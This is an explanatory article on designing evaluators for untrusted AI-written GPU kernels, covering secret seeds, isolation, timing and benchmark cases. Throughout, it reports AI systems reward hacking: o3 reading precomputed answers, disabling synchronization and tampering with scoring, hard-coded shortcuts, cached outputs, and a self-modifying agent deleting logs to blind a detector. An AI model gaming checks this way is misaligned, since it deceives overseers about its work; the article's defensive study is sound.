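# Evaluating untrusted code when the evaluator owns the inputs, the answers and the clock

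## What does an evaluator of untrusted code do, and how can it be fooled?

An evaluator of untrusted code is a program that runs and scores another program, called the *candidate*, without assuming that it follows the rules. Programming contests use such evaluators, as do companies that train AI systems to write software. The evaluator runs the code an AI system submits, and the score is used to train the system or rank it on a leaderboard. If a candidate can score well without doing the work, training will tend to produce candidates that do so, because it reinforces whatever scores highest. A design called judge-owns-ground-truth aims to prevent this ("judge" is another word for the evaluator). The evaluator itself generates the test inputs, recomputes the correct outputs and times the code, so that a candidate can raise its score only by computing acceptable answers faster.

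Most of the evidence comes from *kernels*, programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), often for only microseconds. AI models do most of their arithmetic in kernels, so a faster one saves money. A kernel is scored on both correctness and speed, and a candidate can fake either.

### One kernel and its score

To score a candidate that multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the evaluator needs a *reference*, a trusted implementation that defines the correct output for each input. In kernel benchmarks, the reference is usually a few lines of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The evaluator gives the same two matrices to the reference and the candidate and compares the results entry by entry.

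Exact equality would be too strict. Each entry is a sum of 4,096 products, computers round as they add, and a kernel that adds in a different order rounds differently. So the evaluator sets a *tolerance*, the largest numerical difference that still counts as correct. The announcement of a well-known kernel benchmark, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, gives a tolerance of 0.01, both absolute and relative. In PyTorch's usual way of combining the two, a candidate's value $c$ passes against a reference value $r$ if

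$$|c - r| \le 0.01 + 0.01\,|r|$$

so where the reference has 80, anything from 79.19 to 80.81 will do.

To measure speed, the evaluator compares the candidate's running time with a reference time, the *baseline*. The speedup is the baseline time divided by the candidate's time, so a candidate that takes 1.5 milliseconds against a baseline of 3 milliseconds has a speedup of 2×. The *verdict* consists of a pass or fail and the speedup.

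The baseline is often the reference's own running time, but choosing a different one can greatly change a candidate's apparent speedup. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* (2017), a page of the library's documentation, times a larger multiplication on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. It takes 0.11 seconds at full single precision and 0.016 seconds in TF32, a mode that rounds the inputs to fewer bits, but the relative error grows from 0.000039 to 0.0022. If the tolerance admits that error, a candidate that only switches on TF32 looks about seven times faster than a full-precision baseline, but no faster than a TF32 baseline.

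### A simple evaluator

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set out 250 tasks of this kind, from single operations such as matrix multiplication up to whole neural networks. Their early evaluator is about as simple as one can be:

1. It loads the candidate, a Python file with GPU code inside it, into its own process and compiles the GPU code.
2. It generates random inputs of the size and precision that the task prescribes.
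3. It runs the reference on these inputs and keeps the output.
4. It runs the candidate on the same inputs and compares the two outputs. The candidate must match on five sets of inputs; the Stanford lab stopped at five to keep evaluation quick.
5. It times the reference and the candidate over repeated runs.
6. It reports the ratio of the two times.

To rank AI models over many tasks, Ouyang and colleagues count the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is both correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the baseline:

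$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and the term in the sum is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With $p=0$, speed has no effect and the formula gives the rate of correct answers. With $p=1$, it gives the share of tasks on which the model's code was correct and faster than PyTorch. In early 2025, the best models achieved this on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *KernelBench* describes a version that keeps five correctness trials by default, runs 100 timing trials, and adds a check of the candidate's source code before scoring.

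Step 1 loads the candidate into the evaluator's Python process, where it shares the evaluator's memory and can replace its functions while they are in use. The candidate can then reach the reference output that the evaluator keeps in step 3, the comparison in step 4 and the timer in step 5. A *channel* is any route by which a candidate can influence the verdict. The only intended channel is the quality of the kernel, but sharing a process opens several more.

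### What the evaluator has to know about GPUs

GPUs add some channels of their own, and these exist even when nobody tampers with anything.

Programs on the main processor launch GPU work asynchronously. NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Execution* explains that a launch returns immediately, often before the GPU has finished the work and sometimes before it has started. An evaluator that stops its clock when the call returns has therefore timed only the launch. It has to *synchronize* first, i.e. wait for the GPU to finish, and PyTorch's documentation warns that timings without this step are inaccurate.

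The work waits in queues called *streams*. The GPU runs the operations within one stream in order, but work on different streams can overlap. To time a kernel, a programmer can put a marker (an *event*) into the stream before and after the kernel, and each marker records the time when it reaches the front of the queue. The difference between the two times measures the work between the markers in that stream, but it can miss work on another stream.

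GPU memory also keeps old data. PyTorch keeps memory that a program has released and reuses it, because that is faster than getting more from the system. A new array may therefore occupy the same memory as an old one and contain the old numbers until something overwrites them. The GPU's hardware caches, which are small, fast stores close to the computing units, also hold recently used data, so a second run on the same inputs can be faster than the first.

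### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is raising a score by exploiting how it is computed, without doing the intended task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward, but people now also use it for cheating on tests, where the system receives no reward. The term applies whether or not the AI system understood that it was cheating. According to NIST, the US standards agency, violating the evaluator's intent spoils a measurement, whatever the model's intent was.

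The Stanford lab collected the common patterns in a post on its revised benchmark, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*:

- The candidate contains no new kernel and calls existing library routines.
- The candidate contains a new kernel but never runs it, and gets its answer from a simpler implementation or a library routine.
- The candidate computes nothing, and the evaluator reads the reference's leftover output from reused memory and takes it for the candidate's.
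- The timing is wrong, because the evaluator synchronizes at the wrong point or because the work runs on one stream while the clock watches another.

These are not equally serious. A candidate that calls the library's matrix multiplication does multiply the matrices, and an accurate clock will measure how long that takes. It breaks the rule that the model should write its own kernel, which matters for a benchmark of kernel-writing skill but might not matter to a user who only wants a fast, correct program. Leftover memory and faulty timing are worse because they make the evaluator's verdict false.

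The post also recommends a *plausibility bound*, the shortest time the hardware could need for the work. Multiplying the two 4,096-wide matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An NVIDIA H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion a second in a common 16-bit format, so no kernel that does the full multiplication in that format can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. A shorter time means that something has gone wrong, but a longer one is little evidence that the kernel did the work. New exploits appeared as the lab patched the known ones, and it still advises people to read any high-scoring kernel themselves.

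### The cases of 2025

The best-known embarrassment involved Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. In February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system in which language models write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs, test them, and use the fastest to create improved versions. The paper reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those tasks and speedups of 50× or more for some operations. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100×.

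Outsiders who tried the kernels could not reproduce the gains. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of them and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to escape the correctness check. Sakana AI acknowledged this within days. In its statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said this happened in "a number of cases", while the wording in the paper is "a small percentage of cases". The company then hardened its evaluator.

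That September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a larger correction in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. A newer version of the system averaged a 3.13× speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks. When they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49×. Some of the cheating kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120×.

A candidate can also fool an evaluator without tampering with it. One of the main examples in the February paper, with a reported speedup of 112× in the paper's first version, was a task that chains a convolution, a normalization and a mean. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later excluded that task because its correct answer is zero for every input. The normalization centres the numbers on zero, and the mean then averages them. A candidate that ignores its input and writes zeros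 would pass, and isolating it from the evaluator would not prevent this.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. METR had run OpenAI's model o3 on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, it found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of harder problems in AI research engineering, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or roughly 30%, and on one task o3 did it in every run. METR tentatively suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function. The difficulty of the tasks or differences in the software around the model might also explain it.

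In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its submission found the correct answer that the evaluator had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the synchronization that the timing relied on, so it appeared to take almost no time. In other runs, o3 tampered with the comparison or with the function that issued the score. All of these attacks exploit the process that the simple evaluator shares with the submission.

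Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference when METR tried several wordings on one task, with twenty runs each. o3 seems to have understood what the user wanted, at least in the kernel case, since it answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether its plan there was what the user intended. METR also worries that punishing the hacks a monitor catches would teach models to hide them, and considers repairing the scoring function more robust, though more difficult.

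Later work has found the same behaviour in models other than o3 and on tasks other than writing kernels. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to provoke reward hacking, observed it in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents and found that frontier models could hack 16% of them from the task description alone. Researchers now also check Sakana AI's public archive of kernels before relying on it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses the archive for comparison only after a review that removes kernels that game the test or merely call PyTorch.

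Zhang and colleagues rescored seven models on KernelBench with a TF32 baseline and extra hidden tests. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch. Some of that drop came from the fairer baseline rather than from cheating. On tasks that chain several operations, the baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it by only another 0.03. On single operations, where shortcuts are easier, the hidden tests alone lowered its average from 1.37× to 1.17×.

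### Inputs, answers and clock

The evaluator can control three things. The first is the inputs, because a candidate can skip work when its author can guess them. The standard tests that Zhang and colleagues examined drew every number from between 0 and 1. ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, so its output on these tests was the same as its input. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that recognised the size of the test input and returned that input unchanged. The kernel passed, with a speedup of 374×. It would have failed on inputs that included negative numbers.

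The second is the answers. The evaluator can compute them with its own reference, and keep both the answers and the comparison where the candidate's code can't read or change them. The third is the clock, which the evaluator can start and stop from outside the candidate's reach, after making sure the GPU has finished the work on every stream.

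## Why does evaluator control leave the candidate only computation?

When the evaluator controls the inputs, the answers and the clock, the candidate can't tamper with any of the three to change the verdict. Writing the verdict as a formula and checking each term shows whether the candidate can tamper with anything else that affects it.

Let $s$ be the *secret seed*, a number that the evaluator hides from the candidate and its author, and let $G$ be the generator that turns the seed into test inputs. The candidate is $C$ and the reference is $R$. For each test $i$ from 1 to $n$, the evaluator draws an input, receives the candidate's output and computes the correct one:

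$$x_i = G(s, i), \qquad y_i = C(x_i), \qquad z_i = R(x_i)$$

The candidate passes if $d(y_i, z_i) \le \tau$ on all $n$ tests, where $d$ measures the distance between two outputs and $\tau$ is the tolerance. A missing or malformed output counts as infinitely distant. A candidate that passes also gets a speed score,

$$S = \frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i t_i}$$

where $b_i$ is the baseline time for input $i$ and $t_i$ is the evaluator's clock reading for the candidate.

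The same pattern is used outside kernel evaluation. *LabFactory* (2026) uses it, without the clock, to grade solvers that AI agents have built. The host machine runs the solver on inputs $x_i$, collects the outputs and scores them against references that it withholds from the solver.

### Who can write each quantity?

| Quantity | Who should determine it | If the candidate can change it |
|---|---|---|
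| Seed $s$ and generator $G$ | Evaluator | It can pick inputs whose answers it already has |
| Inputs $x_i$, as the reference reads them | Evaluator | The reference solves a different problem |
| Reference $R$ and answers $z_i$ | Evaluator | Wrong outputs count as correct |
| Distance $d$ and tolerance $\tau$ | Evaluator | Any output passes |
| Baseline times $b_i$ | Evaluator | A slower baseline raises the speedup |
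| Start and stop of the clock | Evaluator | The measured time means nothing |
| The stored verdict | Evaluator | Nothing else in the table matters |
| Outputs $y_i$ | Candidate | This is intended |
| The moment each output is ready | Candidate | This is intended |

The inputs and the baseline are easy to overlook. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects weaknesses of KernelBench from public reports, including one in which the candidate overwrites its inputs. If the reference then runs on the same arrays, it uses the altered numbers and the two outputs agree trivially. The evaluator therefore needs a private copy of the inputs. The candidate can also affect the baseline, because code running in the same process shares numerical settings, such as the precision of matrix multiplication. The evaluator in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) records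 these settings and restores them before it times the reference, so that a candidate can't gain by slowing the reference down.

### Five conditions

The design works if five conditions hold:

- *Isolation*: the candidate cannot alter the evaluator's state.
- *Freshness*: neither the candidate nor its author can predict an input before the call that delivers it.
- *Binding*: the run that the evaluator times is the run whose output it checks.
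- *Completion*: the clock stops only when the output is final.
- *Adequacy*: the inputs and the tolerance rule out cheap stand-ins for the real computation.

Isolation takes care of every row in the table that the evaluator should determine. Once the evaluator has drawn the seed, the candidate can no longer affect the inputs, the answers, the tolerance or the baseline, and the verdict $V$ depends on what is left:

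$$V = f(y_1, \dots, y_n;\; t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

So two candidates that return the same outputs with the same clock readings get the same verdict, whatever else they do. Computer scientists call this kind of property *noninterference*. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) defines a version for scoring AI agents, "decision noninterference", which requires that incidental state, such as the order of the evidence, not influence the verdict.

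Freshness, binding and completion make the clock readings honest. Let $a_i$ be the moment when the candidate first receives $x_i$, and $f_i$ the moment when $y_i$ takes its final value. The evaluator starts the clock no later than $a_i$ and, by completion, stops it no earlier than $f_i$. Therefore

$$t_i \ge f_i - a_i$$

Freshness means that the candidate could not have begun work on $x_i$ before $a_i$. Binding means that the evaluator compares $z_i$ with the output that became final at $f_i$. The measured time may be too long, for example because it includes copying data, but it is never too short.

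When the evaluator controls the inputs, the answers and the clock, the candidate can raise its score only by returning acceptable outputs sooner. If adequacy also holds, meaning that the only way to get acceptable outputs on these inputs is to do the work, then the candidate has to do the work, which is called *forced computation*.

The argument depends heavily on adequacy. The other four conditions are mostly engineering, and an evaluator's author can hope to meet them once and reuse the result. Adequacy has to hold for each task separately, and proving it requires knowing the least work the task needs at the given tolerance. Kernel benchmarks have no such proofs. Their authors choose varied inputs and a strict tolerance, then look for shortcuts.

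An evaluator that gives only a pass or fail can work without binding and completion. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents one for coding tasks, called SplitBench. In SplitBench, "Only the candidate and the evidence can influence the verdict", where the evidence is whatever the candidate's code returns or leaves behind. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks to this design. Four of the tasks they left out set a speed target. SplitBench assumes that the candidate controls everything in the environment where it runs, which would include a clock.

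### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Without isolation, the formula for $V$ has extra arguments, and protecting the scoring function alone does not remove them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself. A hidden detector checked the agent's logs for a certain fault. One candidate kept the fault but removed the logging, which left the detector intact but without the evidence it needed.

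Even the output a candidate is allowed to return can break isolation. In one of Houlamy and colleagues' conversions, the grader used a number from the candidate's output to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. A reviewing agent found the flaw. SplitBench now runs each grader under a memory limit and accepts output only in a fixed format and up to a fixed size.

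Suppose instead that isolation holds but the candidate's author can predict the inputs. The author can then compute the answers in advance and include them in the code. The evaluator checks real outputs with an untampered clock, but it measures only the speed of a lookup. Inputs can also stop being new during a run, because timing loops often repeat a call on the same data. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with hardware limits, reports candidates that stored an output under the memory address of its input and returned it when that address came up again. Its evaluator now shifts the addresses by 256 bytes on every repetition.

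The seed must also not be chosen by anyone who could benefit from the choice. An author who may resubmit without limit can keep doing so until a draw is favourable, and an operator who favours a candidate can try several seeds and publish the best result. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* makes the general point that statistics about random draws prove little when an interested party can select the draw. It proposes taking the random key from a public source of randomness, or publishing a cryptographic hash of the key before the runs and the key itself with the results.

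Binding fails by construction in the simple evaluator of early KernelBench, because it checks the outputs of some runs and then times others. A candidate that can tell the two kinds of run apart can compute carefully in the first and do nothing in the second. The checked outputs are then correct and the recorded times are accurate, but they belong to different runs. The evaluator can fix this directly by checking the outputs of the timed runs. It could instead make the two kinds of run indistinguishable, but then its author has to think of every clue, including memory addresses, the number of earlier calls and the state of the caches. LabFactory has a related problem, which is that a solver might recognise cases, so it assigns new case identifiers and shuffles the input fields before the final evaluation.

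If completion fails, the candidate returns before it has finished. On a GPU this can happen by accident, through an asynchronous launch or work on a second stream. It can also happen in Python, where a candidate can return an object that looks like an array of results but computes them only when something reads it. If the evaluator stops the clock before reading the object, the work isn't timed and the check still succeeds. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids this by putting the candidate's kernel into a complete system for serving a language model and timing the whole system. The next operation uses the kernel's output immediately, so unfinished work either adds to the measured delay or produces wrong results. However, this measures the kernel itself less precisely, since it may account for only a small part of the total time.

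Adequacy can fail even when everything else holds. For example, a task might average a million random numbers between 0 and 1. The average differs for every seed but stays close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. KernelBench's early tolerance of 0.01, absolute and relative, allows an error of about 0.015 here, or some fifty standard deviations. A candidate that always answers 0.5 will pass on practically any seed, and drawing more seeds will not help. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* lists this pattern among its known weaknesses, for tasks that compute a loss (a single number that measures a model's average error). To fix it, the evaluator has to change the input distribution, the tolerance or the task.

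Isolation does not make tests adequate, and *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It formally models the path from an AI agent's actions to its score, and applies the model to 178 benchmark tasks that agents had exploited. For each of six isolation mechanisms, it examines which exploits that mechanism would have prevented on its own. Running the grader in a separate environment did best. In four categories (hidden information, the grader's own files, undeclared inputs and forged scores), it closed the routes on 82–95% of the exposed tasks. But none of the six mechanisms helped with tasks whose tests accept the wrong thing, or with graders that treat a crash or a malformed output as a success, which is why the formula above has to count such outputs as infinitely distant.

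Houlamy and colleagues found much the same when they ran an AI attacker on their converted tasks. Of its 64 undeserved passes, 47 came from weak tests inherited from the original tasks, and none came from a flaw in SplitBench. One of these tests only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in a file, so a file containing millions of numbers passed.

### What has to stay secret, and for how long

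Isolation, as defined above, covers writing but not reading. The two are easy to confuse because one badly placed boundary usually permits both. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists unauthorized release and unauthorized modification of information as separate violations, and notes that an intruder can change information without seeing it.

Modification destroys the integrity of an evaluator's verdict, while release leaves the verdict formally correct but worthless. In one task that Houlamy and colleagues converted, the candidate had to find the best moves on a chessboard. The attacker found the expected answer in a comment in the grader's code and submitted it. The grader compared the right values and reported the result correctly, but the attacker had not solved the problem. The o3 kernel that METR caught involved both violations, since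 it read the answer and disabled the synchronization.

Forcing the candidate to compute therefore requires some secrecy as well as isolation. The seed must stay hidden until the candidate has received its inputs, and the answers $z_i$ must stay out of its reach until it has returned its outputs. The evaluator can compute the answers after that, from its private copy of the inputs. If it computes them earlier, it has to keep the candidate from reading them. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes an evaluator that holds on to the reference's output until the comparison is over, so that the candidate cannot receive the answers in reused GPU memory.

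An evaluator that computes the answers from a new seed for every run can publish everything afterwards, because old answers are of no use to a later candidate. A benchmark with a fixed list of answers has to keep the list secret for as long as anyone uses it. On SplitBench, 12 of the 64 undeserved passes relied only on answers that were already public. When the answers are computed for each run, the evaluator's code and the reference can be public from the start. A candidate may even contain a copy of the reference, but it will then run at the reference's speed.

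### What forced computation does not force

A pass establishes that $d(C(x_i), R(x_i)) \le \tau$ only for the $n$ inputs the evaluator drew. A candidate that is wrong on one input in a million will nearly always pass, and sampling probabilities determine how much a given number of random tests can exclude. Inputs that the generator never produces remain untested however many draws the evaluator makes. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier benchmark because, in part of it, all the test cases for a task had the same input configuration, so a kernel that worked only for that shape could pass.

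The candidate can also choose its method. It can use an algorithm that needs fewer operations, round more coarsely than the reference within the tolerance, or call someone else's code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six ways in which a model in training avoided writing a useful kernel. Some, such as calling the library or never running the new kernel, are also on the Stanford lab's list. In another, the code ran a kernel but ignored the result. The answers still came from a real computation, so the code would pass a check of outputs and time. To catch these cases, the training system analyses which parts of the source code can be reached and uses a language model to judge the code.

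Such checks are weaker than the evaluator's comparison because they depend on recognising what code does from its text. An evaluator needs them only if its purpose is to measure or teach kernel writing.

SplitBench leaves candidates the same freedom. One task asked for new statistical functions in a data library, and a candidate passed by forwarding the calls to pandas, a different library that already has those functions. The Python values were correct, and the grader could not detect that pandas had produced them.

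### Where the ideas come from

Security engineers worked out most of these conditions in the early 1970s, when organisations began to share large computers among people who did not trust each other.

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program might leak the data to the program's owner, or it "may not perform as advertised". Lampson set the second problem aside because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. The second problem is the evaluator's main one, and the evaluator can address it because, unlike Lampson's customer, it has a reference to compare with.

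Lampson's work on leaks still applies here. His first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it cannot keep information from one call to the next. A memoryless candidate could not return a stored output in a timing loop. He also coined the term *covert channel* for a route that nobody intended for communication, such as a program's effect on the load of the machine. He counted the bill for the service among the intended routes, and it can carry a few bits of information to the program's owner. An evaluator's verdict can leak information in the same way. The author learns a little about the hidden tests from each verdict, and this information adds up over many submissions unless the tests change.

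The *reference monitor* comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. ("Reference" here means a program's access to data or to another program, not a trusted implementation.) The monitor compares every such access with a list of what the user may do. Anderson required three things of the mechanism:

1. Nobody can tamper with it, since otherwise it protects nothing.
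2. The system always invokes it. Any program exempt from it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
3. It is small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works.

Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell operating system of the time, and it failed. Much of the system ran with its memory checks suspended, and with 200,000–300,000 instructions it was too large to verify. An evaluator that shares its Python process with the candidate fails for similar reasons. The candidate can tamper with it, and the code that must be trusted includes Python, PyTorch and everything else the process has loaded. Anderson's third requirement favours a small evaluator in a separate process, though exactly where to draw the process boundary is another design question.

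Anderson also wrote in the study that if a team of hired attackers fails to break in, one can say only that the system's security is unknown. By that standard, an AI attacker's failure to find a flaw in SplitBench is encouraging but proves little, especially because the attacker's instructions ruled out attacks on the container and the network controls. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed those parts separately.

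Saltzer and Schroeder turned this experience into design principles. The best known is *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object. They also warn about systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An evaluator relies on an earlier check in this way when it verifies a candidate once and then times it a hundred times without looking at the outputs. Binding applies complete mediation to those timed runs. The secret seed is the kind of key required by another principle, *open design*, which bases protection on keys that are easy to guard rather than on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism.

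They also explain why the table of quantities above can never be quite complete. "No unauthorized use" is a negative requirement, and proving it means showing that you have anticipated every possible threat. Lampson likewise doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. The formal argument is valid if the conditions hold, but whether isolation holds on a real machine with a real GPU driver is an empirical question.

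### Four principles from 2026

CANN Bench is a benchmark from Huawei for kernels on the company's Ascend processors, with 53 operations and 1,060 public test cases. Gao and colleagues base its defence against reward hacking on four principles, which overlap with the five conditions without matching them one to one:

| Principle in CANN Bench | Closest condition |
|---|---|
| The submitted kernel is the implementation being measured | Binding, plus a rule about whose code does the work |
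| The candidate stays on the target device | Completion, plus a rule about where the work happens |
| Outputs are real data, and the evaluator validates them case by case | Completion and binding |
| The evaluator keeps control of the measurement | Isolation |

The first two principles do more than force the candidate to compute the answer. CANN Bench forbids a candidate to pass the task to an existing library, even if the library's answer is right, because the benchmark is meant to measure kernel writing. The rule about the device also matters for timing, because CANN Bench times the work on the Ascend chip and would miss any work that a candidate moved to the main processor. The rule would matter less if the clock covered the whole call.

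Freshness and adequacy have no principle of their own, but other parts of the design cover them. For adequacy, each operation's public cases must include extreme values of the number format and special values such as infinity, and at least half must have sizes that do not fit the hardware neatly. For freshness, Gao and colleagues plan to score submissions on 80 hidden cases per operation as well as the 20 public ones. The evaluator can also repeat a successful test on newly drawn inputs, which would catch a candidate that had stored its first output, but this second trial is optional and off in the default leaderboard setting. Hidden cases protect less well than a new seed for every run, because they lose their value once they leak.

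CANN Bench also has a check for failures that Gao and colleagues did not foresee. Each test case has a plausibility bound, calculated from the operation counts and the peak speeds of the chip's units. A candidate that beats the bound keeps its score, but the evaluator flags the case for review. Gao and colleagues say such a result could mean that the bound was too loose, that the candidate exploited the measurement, or that their model of the hardware left something out.

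## How should the evaluator generate its test inputs?

The evaluator can draw new inputs for every evaluation, after the candidate's author has handed over the code, so that the author can't prepare answers in advance. The inputs also have to come from a wide enough range, or all of them will fail to expose the same shortcut in the code.

### From frozen submission to discarded inputs

An evaluation with new inputs goes like this:

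1. *Freeze.* The evaluator copies the candidate's code and computes a cryptographic hash of the copy, which serves as a fingerprint. From then on it runs only this copy.
2. *Draw.* It takes a secret seed from the operating system's source of randomness.
3. *Generate.* It turns the seed into inputs outside the candidate's process and keeps a private copy of them.
4. *Run.* It hands the candidate one input at a time, with the clock running, and collects the outputs.
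5. *Discard.* It throws the inputs and answers away and logs the seed next to the fingerprint.

The evaluator has to freeze the code before drawing the seed, since otherwise anyone who learned the seed could adapt the code to it. *Real2SimLab* (2026), a platform for building simulations of real scenes, runs the frozen program offline from a read-only directory and refuses any program that no longer matches its fingerprint. It also passes the program a random seed, but this seed needn't be secret because it only feeds the program's own random choices, so that two runs can be compared.

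The secret seed has to be hard to guess as well as hidden. If the generator is public and there are only a million possible seeds, a candidate could try each one until it reproduced its first input, then compute the rest in advance. Even a long seed may not be enough, because ordinary random number generators are designed for good statistical properties, and a candidate can recover the internal state of some of them from enough output. It is safer to derive a separate seed for each test from the secret one with a cryptographic hash.

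The timed runs need new inputs too. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 722 kernels for processors and GPUs, tested what happens when they are fixed instead. One model's code scored a speedup of 5,309× on fixed inputs, because it stored its result and reused it when the same input recurred, but 20× on new inputs.

### Stored tests, secret seeds and fixed seeds

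Many benchmarks store a fixed set of hidden tests instead. *RSI-PDEbench* (2026), which measures agents that improve their own solvers for partial differential equations, has 1,001 cases. A fixed evaluator scores each frozen solver on the hidden cases. Many of these equations have no exact solution, so the benchmark prepares numerical references and checks that they converge as the grid gets finer. Storing the tests avoids repeating this work for every submission. It also lets experts vet each case and makes scores comparable from year to year. The drawback is that any fixed list must stay secret for a long time. LabFactory renames and shuffles stored cases, which makes them harder to recognise but leaves their scientific content unchanged.

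If the generator is public, the evaluator only has to keep the seed secret. It can log the seed and publish it after the evaluation, and anyone with the same version of the generator can then rebuild the inputs and repeat the test. A bigger problem is that one candidate may draw easier inputs than another. An evaluator that ranks candidates can avoid this by freezing them all first and then using one new seed for the whole round.

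The seed hides which inputs will be drawn, but not the patterns the generator gives all of them. In one of Budanaz and colleagues' tasks, the program had to find a match in an array, and the agents could read an input generator that always put the only match in the same part of the array. Twelve final answers searched that part first, so they were correct on everything this generator could produce but wrong whenever an earlier match existed. All twelve failed because the benchmark's generator, which agents can't read, puts an earlier match in every input. This defence works only while that generator stays private. A public generator that covered everything the task permits would have left the agents nothing to exploit.

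A third approach is to fix the random seeds during development and test the winning programs on held-out data afterwards. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends both steps to guard against programs that exploit the evaluation function, and describes the first as "Deterministic evaluation with fixed random seeds". The advice is for users of AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs by evolutionary search. Such a search keeps or drops programs by comparing their scores, and giving every program the same inputs ensures that differences in score come from the code. But the search can adapt to those particular inputs, so the winners also need to be tested on held-out data.

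*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures on how much adaptation to expect when language-model agents evolve programs, such as rules for scheduling jobs in a workshop. The evaluator used the same ten hidden seeds per scenario throughout the search, and Peng and colleagues then tested the final programs on ten new ones. They compared three search methods with three models each. In eight of the nine combinations, the average result was slightly worse on the new seeds, by at most 0.024 on a scale where a published scheduling rule scores 1. Part of that drop may be because the new seeds were harder. The programs were short rules, and the agents didn't know the hidden inputs.

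When the inputs are known, the damage can be much greater. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes a contest to speed up three kernels on a new AI chip, where the grader at first timed one run on one fixed input. Chun's agents proposed kernels that hard-coded properties of that input, such as the position of the word being processed, which was always 137, and a set of values that were always exactly plus or minus one. Chun accepted these shortcuts at first, to see how far they could raise the score.

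Midway through the round, the organisers switched to three inputs generated from fixed, public seeds. Chun read the new grader and concluded that six of the ten shortcuts would fail on it. Chun later banned the other four by an explicit rule and left all 44 affected entries out of the reported results. The new seeds helped because the three inputs differed from one another. Since the seeds were public, an entrant could still have computed all three answers in advance.

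Fixed seeds are fine during a search, where the scores only guide the next attempt. For the final evaluation, a new seed chosen after the code is frozen is better, unless recomputing the reference answers would take too long.

### How many draws are enough?

Suppose that a candidate is wrong on a fraction $p$ of the inputs the generator can produce. It passes one random test with probability $1-p$. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and it passes $n$ tests with probability

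$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-p)^n$$

To bring this below 1%, the evaluator needs $n > \ln 0.01 / \ln(1-p)$, or roughly $4.6/p$ draws when $p$ is small.

| Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Chance of passing 5 tests | Chance of passing 100 tests | Draws needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | practically 0 | 7 |
| 5% | 77% | 0.6% | 90 |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 4,603 |

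The five tests in the early version of KernelBench look very weak, because a candidate that is wrong on one input in twenty passes all five about three times out of four.

Yet Ouyang and colleagues had compared five tests with a hundred, and five did as well. Of 100 generated kernels, 50 passed every test in both cases. Another 19 ran but gave wrong values, failing every test in both cases. The other 31 did not compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) reports the same pattern on two other hardware platforms and also uses five tests.

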